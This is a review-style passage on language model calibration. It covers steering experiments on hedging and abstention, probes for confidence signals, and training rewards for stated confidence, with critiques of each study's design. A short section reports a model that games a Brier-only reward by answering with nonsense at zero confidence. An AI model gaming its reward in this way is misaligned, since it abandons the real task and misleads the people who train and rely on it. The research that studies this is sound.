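Kumaran used steering to test which internal signals affect whether Gemma 4 abstains. He took the direction that separates high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shares with the corresponding direction for token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering along the direction specific to token probability also changed the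 abstention rate, so both signals affect the decision to abstain.

### Hedging, declining to answer and giving a number

Kumaran's models expressed confidence as a class or a number, but people more often see a model's uncertainty as a hedging word or a refusal. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compares hedging, refusal and numerical scores in Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with its reasoning turned off. The comparison uses short stories in which logic determines whether certainty is justified. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and the reader learns that it is not in the white one. The pencil might be in the blue box, but the reader can't be certain unless the story also rules out the red one.

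The model consistently expressed certainty when the story justified it. On the 300 stories that did not settle the matter, it was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it could choose between words such as "is" and "might". The figure rose to 27% when the correct reply was "I don't know", and to 80% when the model had to give a score from 1 to 5 and any score below 5 counted as uncertain.

The three conditions differ in more than the form of expression. In the numerical one, the model had to give its score immediately, without first answering the question. The prompt asked how confident it was "about the answer to the yes/no question". A model that had concluded that the story does not settle the question could reasonably give a 5 because it was certain of that conclusion. Some of the 80% may therefore be due to the ambiguous prompt. Still, a user who sees a 5 will take it as certainty about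 the pencil, so the ambiguity is also a practical problem.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then used transcoders to look for the features behind these replies. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what one block of a layer computes from its input, rather than to rebuild an activation vector. They looked in the middle layers for features that were more active in one kind of story and also pushed the model towards the matching words, either "is" and "did" or "might" and "could".

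The model had no small set of features specific to certainty. Assertive words came mostly from features that were active in both kinds of story. Uncertainty, however, depended on a few dedicated features. When the researchers suppressed the 20 most important of these on stories the model had handled correctly, the share of uncertain replies fell from 99% to zero. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features left certain replies unchanged, as did suppressing random features. On this evidence, Qwen3 4B gives certain replies by default and hedges only if the uncertainty features are active enough to override this.

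Strengthening the 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident replies in the hedging condition. This result is partly circular, because the method had selected features that promote words like "might". Their effect on a different form of expression is a better test. They changed 30 of 82 overconfident replies to "I don't know", which suggests that they represent something more general than a choice of verb. But they corrected only one of 241 overconfident scores, where the model had put an average of 95% of its probability on a score of 5.

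In these three conditions, the researchers strengthened the features only on replies they already knew to be overconfident. In ordinary use, nobody would know in advance which replies those were, and strengthening the features might make justified statements sound doubtful. A further test, which did not select for errors, used 70 questions about probable events, such as whether someone could start a fire using kindling, and 70 about improbable ones. Strengthening the features made some replies less certain in both groups. For improbable events, the effect grew as the researchers strengthened the features more. For probable events, some replies moved from somewhat certain to somewhat uncertain, but the very certain ones did not change.

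The stories involve a narrower kind of uncertainty than a model's doubt about its own knowledge, because each story contains everything needed to judge the pencil's location.

### Components that raise the number

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) examines numerical confidence ratings, which these features hardly moved. The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of factual questions. The model answered each question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. To measure whether the model leaned towards a high or low rating before it wrote the rating, Zhao and colleagues took the average score the network gave to the first tokens of six high numbers, such as 85 and 90, and subtracted the average for six low numbers.

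Zhao and colleagues then took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced only its answer in the prompt with the right one. In some cases this lowered the model's confidence. They used those cases to find which attention heads and feed-forward blocks caused the higher confidence in the wrong answer. These components were mostly in the middle and late layers and acted at the position just before the model's rating. Of Qwen's ten most important components on trivia, at least eight were also in its top ten on each of the other question sets. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million in each model, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

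Zhao and colleagues conclude that a compact circuit inflates confidence and is largely insensitive to whether the answer is right. In each pair of prompts they used, one contained the answer the model had given and the other contained an answer it had not given. This suggests that the circuit might be responding to whether the answer is the one the model itself would give. If so, it would also be insensitive to correctness, and its behavior would be close to the consistency that other confidence signals track and to the readiness to commit that Kumaran describes.

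Interfering with the top ten components lowered the calibration error (ECE) considerably. On trivia, the best steering strength reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.49 to 0.11. In Llama, overwriting the components with average activations reduced it from 0.57 to 0.018, which is almost perfect. Moderate steering left a higher ECE of 0.063 but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161 for overwriting. The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so overwriting probably removed some of the model's ability to tell them apart. A model can lack this ability and still have a low ECE if it gives low confidence to nearly every answer and most of its answers are wrong.

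Differences in the models and outputs studied may explain why one study found a compact circuit for high confidence while another found that certainty is a diffuse default. The features that produced "might" in Qwen3 had almost no influence on its numerical scores, so a separate mechanism may produce those scores. If so, a model could hedge appropriately in its prose and still answer "95" to almost every request for a confidence rating.

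Post-training could explain the inflation. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on human preferences made stated confidence less accurate, and Kumaran suggests that such training may reward a cautious or confident manner whether or not the answer is correct. Both explanations are hypotheses about these particular mechanisms, because neither study compared the same model before and after instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared models with and without instruction tuning, but examined only their outputs and probabilities.

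### What remains of the readout-failure hypothesis

The evidence partly supports the readout-failure hypothesis, that a model fails to use information it already has. Kumaran reversed the subtraction, removing from token probability everything it shared with the confidence classes. The remainder still separated right from wrong answers, with a median AUROC of 0.69. The output probabilities of models that answered without reasoning therefore contained information about correctness that the models' ratings did not reflect.

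But the hypothesis also suggests that the internal signal is not connected to the output, which does not describe Gemma well. Gemma's ratings already depend on an evaluation it carries out while answering, and its decisions to abstain respond to a closely related signal. It is unclear what the evaluation represents. If it is a disposition to stand by an answer, a better rating would have to come from a different signal. If it is an inaccurate estimate of correctness, the rating may already report that estimate fairly well, and the estimate itself needs to improve.

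There may also be less unused information at that position than the hypothesis requires. The probe that predicted correctness from Gemma 4's activations after the answer reached an AUROC of 0.66, about the same as a combination of the two kinds of rating and the token probability. A user who already had those three would have learned almost nothing new from the probe about whether the answer was right. This was one model on one set of hard factual questions, and a linear probe can miss information encoded in a more complicated form. Still, training Gemma to report its post-answer state more exactly could make its stated confidence more faithful without making it much better calibrated.

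## Correcting stated confidence while the model runs

If a model's activations contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states, a direct remedy is to read that estimate while the model runs and push the stated confidence towards it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) do this without retraining the model. They found one direction in the activations that predicts how often a model will answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80, and another that predicts the confidence it states. The two directions are almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04). Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

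### Two directions at right angles

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with three prompts. One asked the model only to solve a problem, one asked only how confident it was that it could solve it, and a joint prompt asked for both. To find the accuracy direction, they sampled 50 answers to each question and recorded the share that were right. They trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the solving prompt, before the model had written anything. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence rating from activations under the rating prompt. The clearest published figures are for the base version of Qwen. On held-out questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated ratings.

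Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions *w* and *v*, regardless of their lengths:

cos(w, v) = w·v / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), and 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3). A value below 0.04 means the two probes have little more in common than random directions would.

Perpendicular probes can still give related readings. If two activation values rise and fall together in every text, a probe that reads only the first and one that reads only the second have a cosine of 0, yet their readings agree perfectly. Miao and Ungar therefore compared whole subspaces. For each property, they trained a probe, removed its direction from the data, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until they had ten directions.

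The angles between the two sets of ten directions averaged 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random subspaces. The strongest correlation between any combination of accuracy readings and any combination of confidence readings was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers and peaked at 0.40. A confidence probe retrained without the accuracy directions kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, while an accuracy probe retrained without the confidence directions kept 72% to 96%. Predicting each property from the other's directions recovered less than 9% of the total explained variation.

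These checks support a fairly strong separation, but "orthogonal" overstates it. A correlation of 0.40 is modest but not negligible, and at one layer the accuracy probe lost more than a quarter of its power. The accuracy directions in these checks were also weak, uniquely accounting for only 17% to 28% of the variation in accuracy, so the checks may have missed part of the signal. In another comparison in the same paper, the directions did overlap. Miao and Ungar built both by subtracting average activations instead of fitting probes, and the cosine under the rating prompt reached +0.26, far above chance in a space of this size.

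### A vector that moves the rating

They built a steering vector to change the confidence the model states. They asked the model each question using eleven versions of the rating prompt, most of which added a note about how confident to be. In one note, they told the model to assume it is "likely wrong unless the problem is trivially simple". For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences across questions to get the vector.

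Comparing ratings within a question controls for its difficulty and topic. Miao and Ungar write that it also controls for the framing of the prompt, but the framing is what differs between the high and low ratings, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to sound cautious. The vector would still be useful for changing the rating, but its success would not show that the model's own doubts normally affect the rating through it.

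They scaled this vector to the average length of the activations at its layer and added α times the result as the model wrote its rating. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, Mistral's average rating was 64.7% without steering, 23.1% at α = −0.75 and 99.0% at α = 0.75. A vector built only from MATH also raised ratings on trivia questions over the same range of α, from 6.0% to 76.5% in Llama but only from 52.7% to 64.3% in Qwen.

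Vectors from the base models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. Miao and Ungar suggest that instruction-tuned models may be overconfident because they fail to express an accuracy signal they still have. But the experiment shows only that the direction for stated confidence survives further training. Miao and Ungar report that the accuracy signal lies in a different direction, and the experiment did not test for it.

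### From a probe reading to a spoken number

A single steering strength would raise or lower every rating together. The complete method chooses a strength for each question:

1. The accuracy probe reads the activations at the end of the question and produces a raw estimate.
2. Isotonic regression converts the raw estimate into a calibrated one. It fits the non-decreasing curve that best matches raw estimates to observed accuracy on a separate set of questions.
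3. On those validation questions, Miao and Ungar try 41 steering strengths from −2 to 2 and record the average stated confidence at each. This gives a curve from strength to confidence.
4. They invert the curve to find the strength that should, on average, produce the calibrated estimate.
5. They steer the model at that strength while it answers the rating prompt. The model solves the problem in a separate, unsteered run.

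In this example with invented numbers, the raw estimate for a problem is 0.55, but the model solved only 40% of validation problems with similar estimates, so isotonic regression sets the target at 40%. The average rating is 55% at a strength of −0.3 and 35% at −0.6. If the curve between these points is a straight line (the actual method uses a smooth curve), a strength of −0.525 should give 40%. The model then rates this problem 50 times at that strength. The ratings average 43% instead of 40% because the curve describes the average question. The model solves the problem in 19 of 50 separate attempts, or 38%, so the final confidence is 5 points too high.

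### What the calibration table leaves out

Miao and Ungar evaluated the complete method on MATH. The table gives ECE in percentage points. SteerConf, a competing method, prompts a model to use different degrees of caution and combines the resulting ratings.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 68.4 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| Stated confidence, unsteered | 14.9 | 35.1 | 36.0 |
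| SteerConf | 46.3 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| Stated confidence, steered | 3.7 | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| Unsteered ECE divided by steered ECE | 4.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 |

The improvement is large in every model, though the ratios in the last row do not match the paper's claimed four- to sevenfold reduction. The objections below come from analyzing the published design, not from experiments.

The table has no row for the probe's own estimate. That estimate is already calibrated after step 2, and software could display it directly. Steering is meant to make the model state the same estimate. Without a row for the probe, readers can't tell whether passing the estimate through the model improves it, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.

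The scores also compare two averages for each question: the mean of 50 confidence ratings and the share of 50 solutions that were right. A user normally sees one rating and one solution. In the example, the 50 ratings could all be close to 43%, or half could be 5% and half 81%. The published score would be the same, but a single rating would be useless in the second case. Averaging also removes the uncertainty about whether a particular solution is right. The squared error for the example is (0.43 − 0.38)² = 0.0025, whereas the expected Brier score against single solutions is 0.0025 + 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.238. The steered Brier scores of 0.021 to 0.035 are therefore not comparable with Brier scores from studies that mark each answer right or wrong.

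Since a constant forecast can also have a low ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on individual questions is more informative. Steering reduced this gap from 20.2 to 10.5 points in Llama, from 40.0 to 9.3 in Mistral and from 36.9 to 11.8 in Qwen. But Miao and Ungar do not report how a constant forecast would score on this measure, or how well the steered ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

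Even perfect calibration after steering would not establish a readout failure, because the method never makes the model use its own accuracy signal. Researchers fit a probe to labelled answers, then steer the model's stated confidence towards the probe's estimate. They could do the same with any other forecast, including one from a classifier that reads only the problem's text. This matters particularly in mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on a model's own activations had no advantage over probes on another model's. A good test would be to steer Llama towards an estimate from Qwen's activations. If this improved Llama's calibration as much as an estimate from its own activations did, the improvement would show that stated confidence is easy to change, not that Llama already represented how likely it was to be right.

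The results also come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, as Miao and Ungar acknowledge, and the calibration table covers one kind of question. Since probes often transfer poorly between tasks, the pipeline might need new labels for medicine or law.

### Whether reasoning spoils or improves the rating

Miao and Ungar also claim that solving a problem contaminates the model's confidence in its solution. The directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned under the rating prompt (cosine up to +0.26) but opposed under the joint prompt (as low as −0.63). Miao and Ungar suggest that the model treats effort on a hard problem as a sign that it is doing well.

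This explanation is doubtful because the joint prompt has the model rate its confidence before solving the problem. A model that follows this order has written no reasoning when it gives its rating, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, which is even earlier. Expecting to solve the problem may change how the model represents confidence, but its written reasoning cannot be the cause. Testing the effect of written reasoning would require another prompt that asks for the solution first.

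Separating the tasks still has a practical advantage. Miao and Ungar report, without giving figures, that steering the rating more strongly under the joint prompt reduced accuracy more. Their method avoids this because it steers only a run that contains no solution.

Reasoning before giving a rating can make the rating considerably more informative. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, 270 questions of fact and mathematics. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting it off or by adding "Wait," when it would have stopped. Without reasoning, its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised this to about 0.80. The model remained overconfident, rating its wrong answers at around 80% on average.

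Some of the gain could come from reasoning changing the answers, since overall accuracy also rose. The factual questions are better evidence because accuracy on them hardly changed. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, it rose from 51% to 53%, while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Grouping ten sampled answers by meaning did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.89 for a similar number of tokens.

Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence to report, and must first write out alternative answers and compare them. As evidence, they gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o mini and had it predict which answer DeepSeek would choose. The spread of GPT-4o mini's predictions detected errors with an AUROC of 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 for DeepSeek's own confidence rating.

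This shows that the reasoning text contains useful information about confidence. The study did not examine the activations, so reasoning might create that information or only bring it into the text. DeepSeek was also instructed to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and in the published example it writes "My confidence is high", so a reader of that text would recover some of the final rating. Even so, the two scores did not match closely on individual questions, where their rank correlation was 0.57.

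Rating each step partway through a solution seems to work less well. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that such ratings rarely register errors. The experimenters took unfinished solutions that ended in a mistaken step and added a confidence tag of 95%, 50% or 10%, or a sentence suggesting that the step contained an error. They collected 21,200 continuations from four models to see whether these additions changed what came next. According to the title, the models responded to inserted doubt even though they failed to monitor themselves. Correcting stated confidence partway through a solution could therefore change the solution as well.

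### Steering hedges instead of numbers

Ordinary answers rarely include percentages, so a similar method for hedging words would be more widely useful. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls how much it hedges. They used a larger language model to score the doubt expressed in each answer, then subtracted the average activation for questions with confident answers from the average for those with hedged answers. Adding this vector made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A vector computed from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

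They used semantic entropy (disagreement among sampled answers) to decide how much the model should hedge. When semantic entropy was higher than the doubt the model expressed, and a detector predicted a wrong answer, they added the vector with a strength equal to the gap, up to a maximum. For example, if both quantities run from 0 to 1, an answer with a semantic entropy of 0.8 and an expressed doubt of 0.2 gets a strength of 0.6 before the cap.

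The table gives percentages averaged over the three question sets, before and after steering. A confident error is a wrong answer that expresses little doubt.

| Model | Confident errors | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
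| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Correct answers fell by one or two percentage points, a small loss compared with the reduction in confident errors. But much of that reduction came from refusals, and the aim was to express doubt without necessarily withholding the answer. In Llama 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points. Refusals replaced wrong answers in 6.7 points of that drop, and only the other 3.4 points were wrong answers that now carried a hedge. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 15.4% to 43.6%.

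Ji and colleagues also steered Llama 8B with random vectors of the same strength. On TriviaQA, the random vectors reduced confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the hedging vector reduced them to 19.0%. Most of the hedging vector's benefit there therefore came from disturbing the model in any direction. The hedging vector had a clearer advantage on the other two sets. On PopQA, for instance, random vectors reduced confident errors from 33.7% to 28.8%, and the hedging vector reduced them to 21.6%.

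To avoid sampling, they also tried replacing semantic entropy with a probe's prediction, but this made the method less selective. On PopQA, the average doubt expressed in Llama's correct answers was 0.39 with the probe, 0.20 with semantic entropy calculated from samples, and 0.17 without steering. Neither version would add a hedge to a mistake the model makes every time.

### Intervening only on suspect answers

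Work from 2026 intervenes after the model has answered, so the intervention cannot change whether the answer is right. Zhao and colleagues applied the same steering strength to every confidence rating. This greatly reduced ECE on trivia, but the best reductions on academic multiple-choice questions were only about 33% in Qwen and 57% in Llama. Steering every rating equally also lowers confidence in correct answers. They present their intervention as a test of the mechanism and do not aim to beat ordinary recalibration of the output.

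Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, try to spare the correct answers. Their models write some reasoning, an answer and then "yes" or "no" for whether they are confident. Qwen3 4B said "yes" on 97.5% of the mathematics problems. A probe reads the activations between the answer and the rating, close to where Kumaran and colleagues found the stored confidence signal in Gemma, and estimates the probability *s* that a confident answer is wrong. If *s* is below 0.5, nothing happens. Otherwise the method multiplies the output of each attention head in the next four layers by

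1 + (g − 1)s

where *g* is a number that training has set for that head. With *g* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.7, for example, the head keeps 44% of its output. Training chooses the values of *g* to turn "yes" into "no" on wrong answers while protecting it on right ones.

The method changed 82.2% of Qwen's mistaken "yes" ratings to "no" when applied at the last token before the rating, but it also changed 10.8% of the justified ones. ECE fell from 21.9 to 11.7 points and AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903. When applied to the five earlier tokens instead, the method corrected 63.3% of the mistaken ratings, wrongly changed 5.1% of the justified ones and reduced ECE to 9.2 points. Gemma 3 4B improved less. At the last token, the method corrected 52.5% of its mistaken ratings and wrongly changed 11.6% of its justified ones.

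The damage matters more than it appears from these percentages, because right answers are usually more common than wrong ones. Suppose the model says "yes" to 1,000 answers, 780 right and 220 wrong. The last-token method would change "yes" to "no" for about 181 of the wrong answers and 84 of the right ones, so almost a third of the new warnings would be false alarms. Acting on the five earlier tokens would give about 139 correct warnings and 40 false ones.

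Li and colleagues also tried ordinary steering, which corrected at most 0.5% of the mistaken ratings. This seems to conflict with Miao and Ungar's results, but it was not a strong test of steering. Li and colleagues normalised their steering vector and tried multiples from 1 to 8. If the normalised vector had a length of 1, even the largest multiple may have been small relative to the activations, whereas Miao and Ungar scaled their vector to the activations' full length. Li and colleagues also estimated the vector by contrasting wrong answers rated "yes" with wrong answers rated "no", and Qwen gave very few "no" ratings.

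Their tables omit the same comparison as Miao and Ungar's. The large rise in AUROC depends on a probe that learned to detect wrong answers, and software could have displayed that probe's estimate directly. The estimate would also be more informative than "yes" or "no".

### Voicing the estimate or printing it

If the goal is one percentage for one answer, printing the probe's number is a better default than steering on present evidence. Printing needs no extra generated text, doesn't vary between samples, and can't change the answer. Steering starts from the same number and adds a step that can miss the target.

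Steering could add information if the model's own rating reflects something about correctness that the probe missed. Two questions with the same target receive the same push, so the one the model would have rated higher without steering will probably still be rated higher with it. The row missing from the table would have tested this.

But overwriting the model's rating can discard information. When Ji and colleagues used uncertainty to detect wrong answers from Llama on PopQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 and expressed doubt 0.62, while the two combined reached 0.76. The gain from combining them was less than 0.01 on the other two question sets. Forcing expressed doubt to follow semantic entropy removes the extra information it could provide. A display could instead show the probe's estimate beside the model's unaltered statement, so that users would notice when the two disagree.

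A model that states the estimate itself has a different advantage, because the doubt becomes part of the text. The doubt stays with the answer when someone copies it into an email or hears it from a voice assistant, and the model can take it into account in what it writes next. Software can provide much of this benefit without steering by inserting a sentence such as "I am about 40% sure" into the reply. Steering would be most valuable in a long answer, where the model needs to state one claim firmly and qualify another in natural prose. These experiments did not test that case, because they used numerical ratings, short answers or a choice between "yes" and "no".

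Steering the model to express a probe's estimate in its own words also hides where the estimate came from. A printed label can identify the probe and the questions researchers used to calibrate it. A steered "I'm not sure" looks like the model's own judgement, although the probe set how doubtful it sounds. If the probe fails on an unfamiliar subject, the user has no separate number to question, and the model will express the mistake as fluently as the rest of its answer.

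## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Once a model has learned to state calibrated confidence, people can read it through an ordinary text interface. Training requires access to the model's activations only beforehand, if at all, whereas steering requires it every time the model states a confidence.

What a model learns depends on the target its stated confidence is trained to match. The simplest target is whether each answer was right. Another is how often the model's answers are right, or how often they agree, when it is asked the same question many times. A third is a signal read from inside the model, and only this one requires researchers to find where the model represents uncertainty. To justify that extra step, training on an internal signal has to work better than training on the model's answers alone.

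### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues point out that this reward scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same as an error. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing which protein the drug sotorasib targets. A guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model maximizes its expected reward by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about grading in their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

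A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average by answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*), so setting *k* to 3 makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while a model with a 70% chance loses 0.2 and should say that it doesn't know. Giving one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and 0.75 for "I don't know" sets the same threshold.

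Training with a threshold teaches a model only whether an answer falls above or below it. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of half a point for abstaining, then asked it for numerical confidence on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model trained for correctness alone. The test was hard for this model because it had learned to abstain, not to give numbers, and the instructions now told it never to abstain.

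### A reward that is highest at the true probability

To teach graded confidence, Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the point for a right answer. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence *q*, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

When the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

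The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1.0 gives 0.40. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs the point for correctness. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. A model could then get a perfect score by answering every question with nonsense and stating a confidence of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it did almost exactly this, and its accuracy and ECE both fell to zero.

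Not every proper scoring rule works in place of the Brier penalty. The logarithmic score, another common choice, gives an honest model an average reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At *p* = 0.5 this is −0.19, lower than the zero the model would get for a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small game in which the model saw at most five draws and had to predict the next one from five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA the logarithmic version did not fall into this behavior and was only slightly worse than the Brier version, probably because *p* was less often in the range where a deliberately wrong answer scores higher.

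### How well the calibration reward works

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and its confidence in the answer. The table compares this training with the alternatives on HotpotQA and on average over six other sets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

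| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
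| Correctness reward, second language model trained as a judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduces accuracy, and it produces better confidence estimates than a separate model trained only to estimate confidence. On HotpotQA, however, the gain comes mostly from removing overconfidence. The Brier score there is 0.37 for the correctness-trained model and 0.21 for the calibration-trained model. Assigning 62% confidence to every answer would score about 0.24, so a constant would achieve most of the improvement. On the other datasets, AUROC is only slightly lower than on HotpotQA, but ECE is seven times as high. The model still ranks its answers about as well on unfamiliar questions, but its percentages no longer match how often it is right.

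Damani and colleagues' trained model did much better than their probe, but this is limited evidence against internal signals because the probe used only the final layer, which is probably not the best one to use. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in two other models that probes work best about 60 to 65% of the way through the network and transfer less well near the output.

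Using this reward doesn't require locating an internal signal, and good calibration doesn't show what the model bases its confidence on. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the training questions, and both paragraphs from another third. A model could learn to lower its confidence when the text lacks the evidence, which requires careful reading but no access to its own state. This can't explain the better-calibrated confidence on trivia questions that come with no paragraphs. There the model must use something else, such as the obscurity of the subject or an internal signal that training has connected to the output.

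The written analysis accounts for only part of the gain. When the trained model skipped it, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In mathematics, the calibration reward lost its advantage over a separate judge. After training on 15,000 problems, both had an ECE of 0.10, and the judge had the higher AUROC, 0.78 to 0.67. A short round of supervised training on written analyses before the reinforcement learning raised the calibration reward's AUROC to 0.78, but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

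The size of the benefit also varies between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.09 when trained with the calibration reward and 0.38 when trained with the correctness reward. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

Correctness can also be the training target without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the tokens in which a model states its confidence, and shows that this loss is a proper scoring rule. The method needs one answer per question and no estimate of the true confidence. The paper reports up to 54.7% lower ECE than the best competing method.

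### Learning from ten answers to each question

A single right or wrong answer is a noisy label, since a model with a 70% chance of being right will be marked wrong three times in ten. Sampling several answers to the same question gives a steadier label. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this on Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was at the top of the scale for 97.7% of trivia questions. That confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on a middle layer reached 0.837.

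Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, counted the right ones and converted the count into a target confidence, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most frequent answer followed by that confidence. Despite the paper's title, the target measures how often the model is right, not how consistent its answers are. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would have a target of 5%.

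Cacioli had preregistered the procedure, including a rule to train only on questions whose most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods. This version failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the preregistered decision rule required stopping. The filter had removed nearly every example of low confidence. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target confidence of 95%, so the model could fit its training data by saying 95% every time.

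After seeing this result, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same targets shuffled between questions stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets, not from practice with the format. This second result is exploratory, from one model and one training run, and does not overturn the failure of the registered experiment. It does suggest that a model needs examples containing doubt to learn to express it.

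The rescued model also did not learn graded confidence. It said 5% for 494 test questions and 95% for 498, but was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second, which implies an expected calibration error of about 0.18. It learned these two extremes because, in the training data, the original model had got all ten answers right on 48% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36%. Renaming the two levels 22% and 77% would correct the calibration error, but the model's confidence would still not be graded.

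Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. The filtered version, trained only on questions where the most frequent answer was right, lost about as much, so exposure to wrong answers is unlikely to be the main cause. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, a surprisingly large jump for a model trained on trivia. The shuffled control stayed at 56.1%, but software could extract an answer from only 66 of its 498 replies, so its score is weak evidence.

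Cacioli calls the gap between the rescued model's AUROC of 0.774 and the ten samples' 0.999 a compression loss. But the 0.999 comes from counting the correct answers among the samples, which requires the answer key. A user who sampled ten answers would see only how much they agree.

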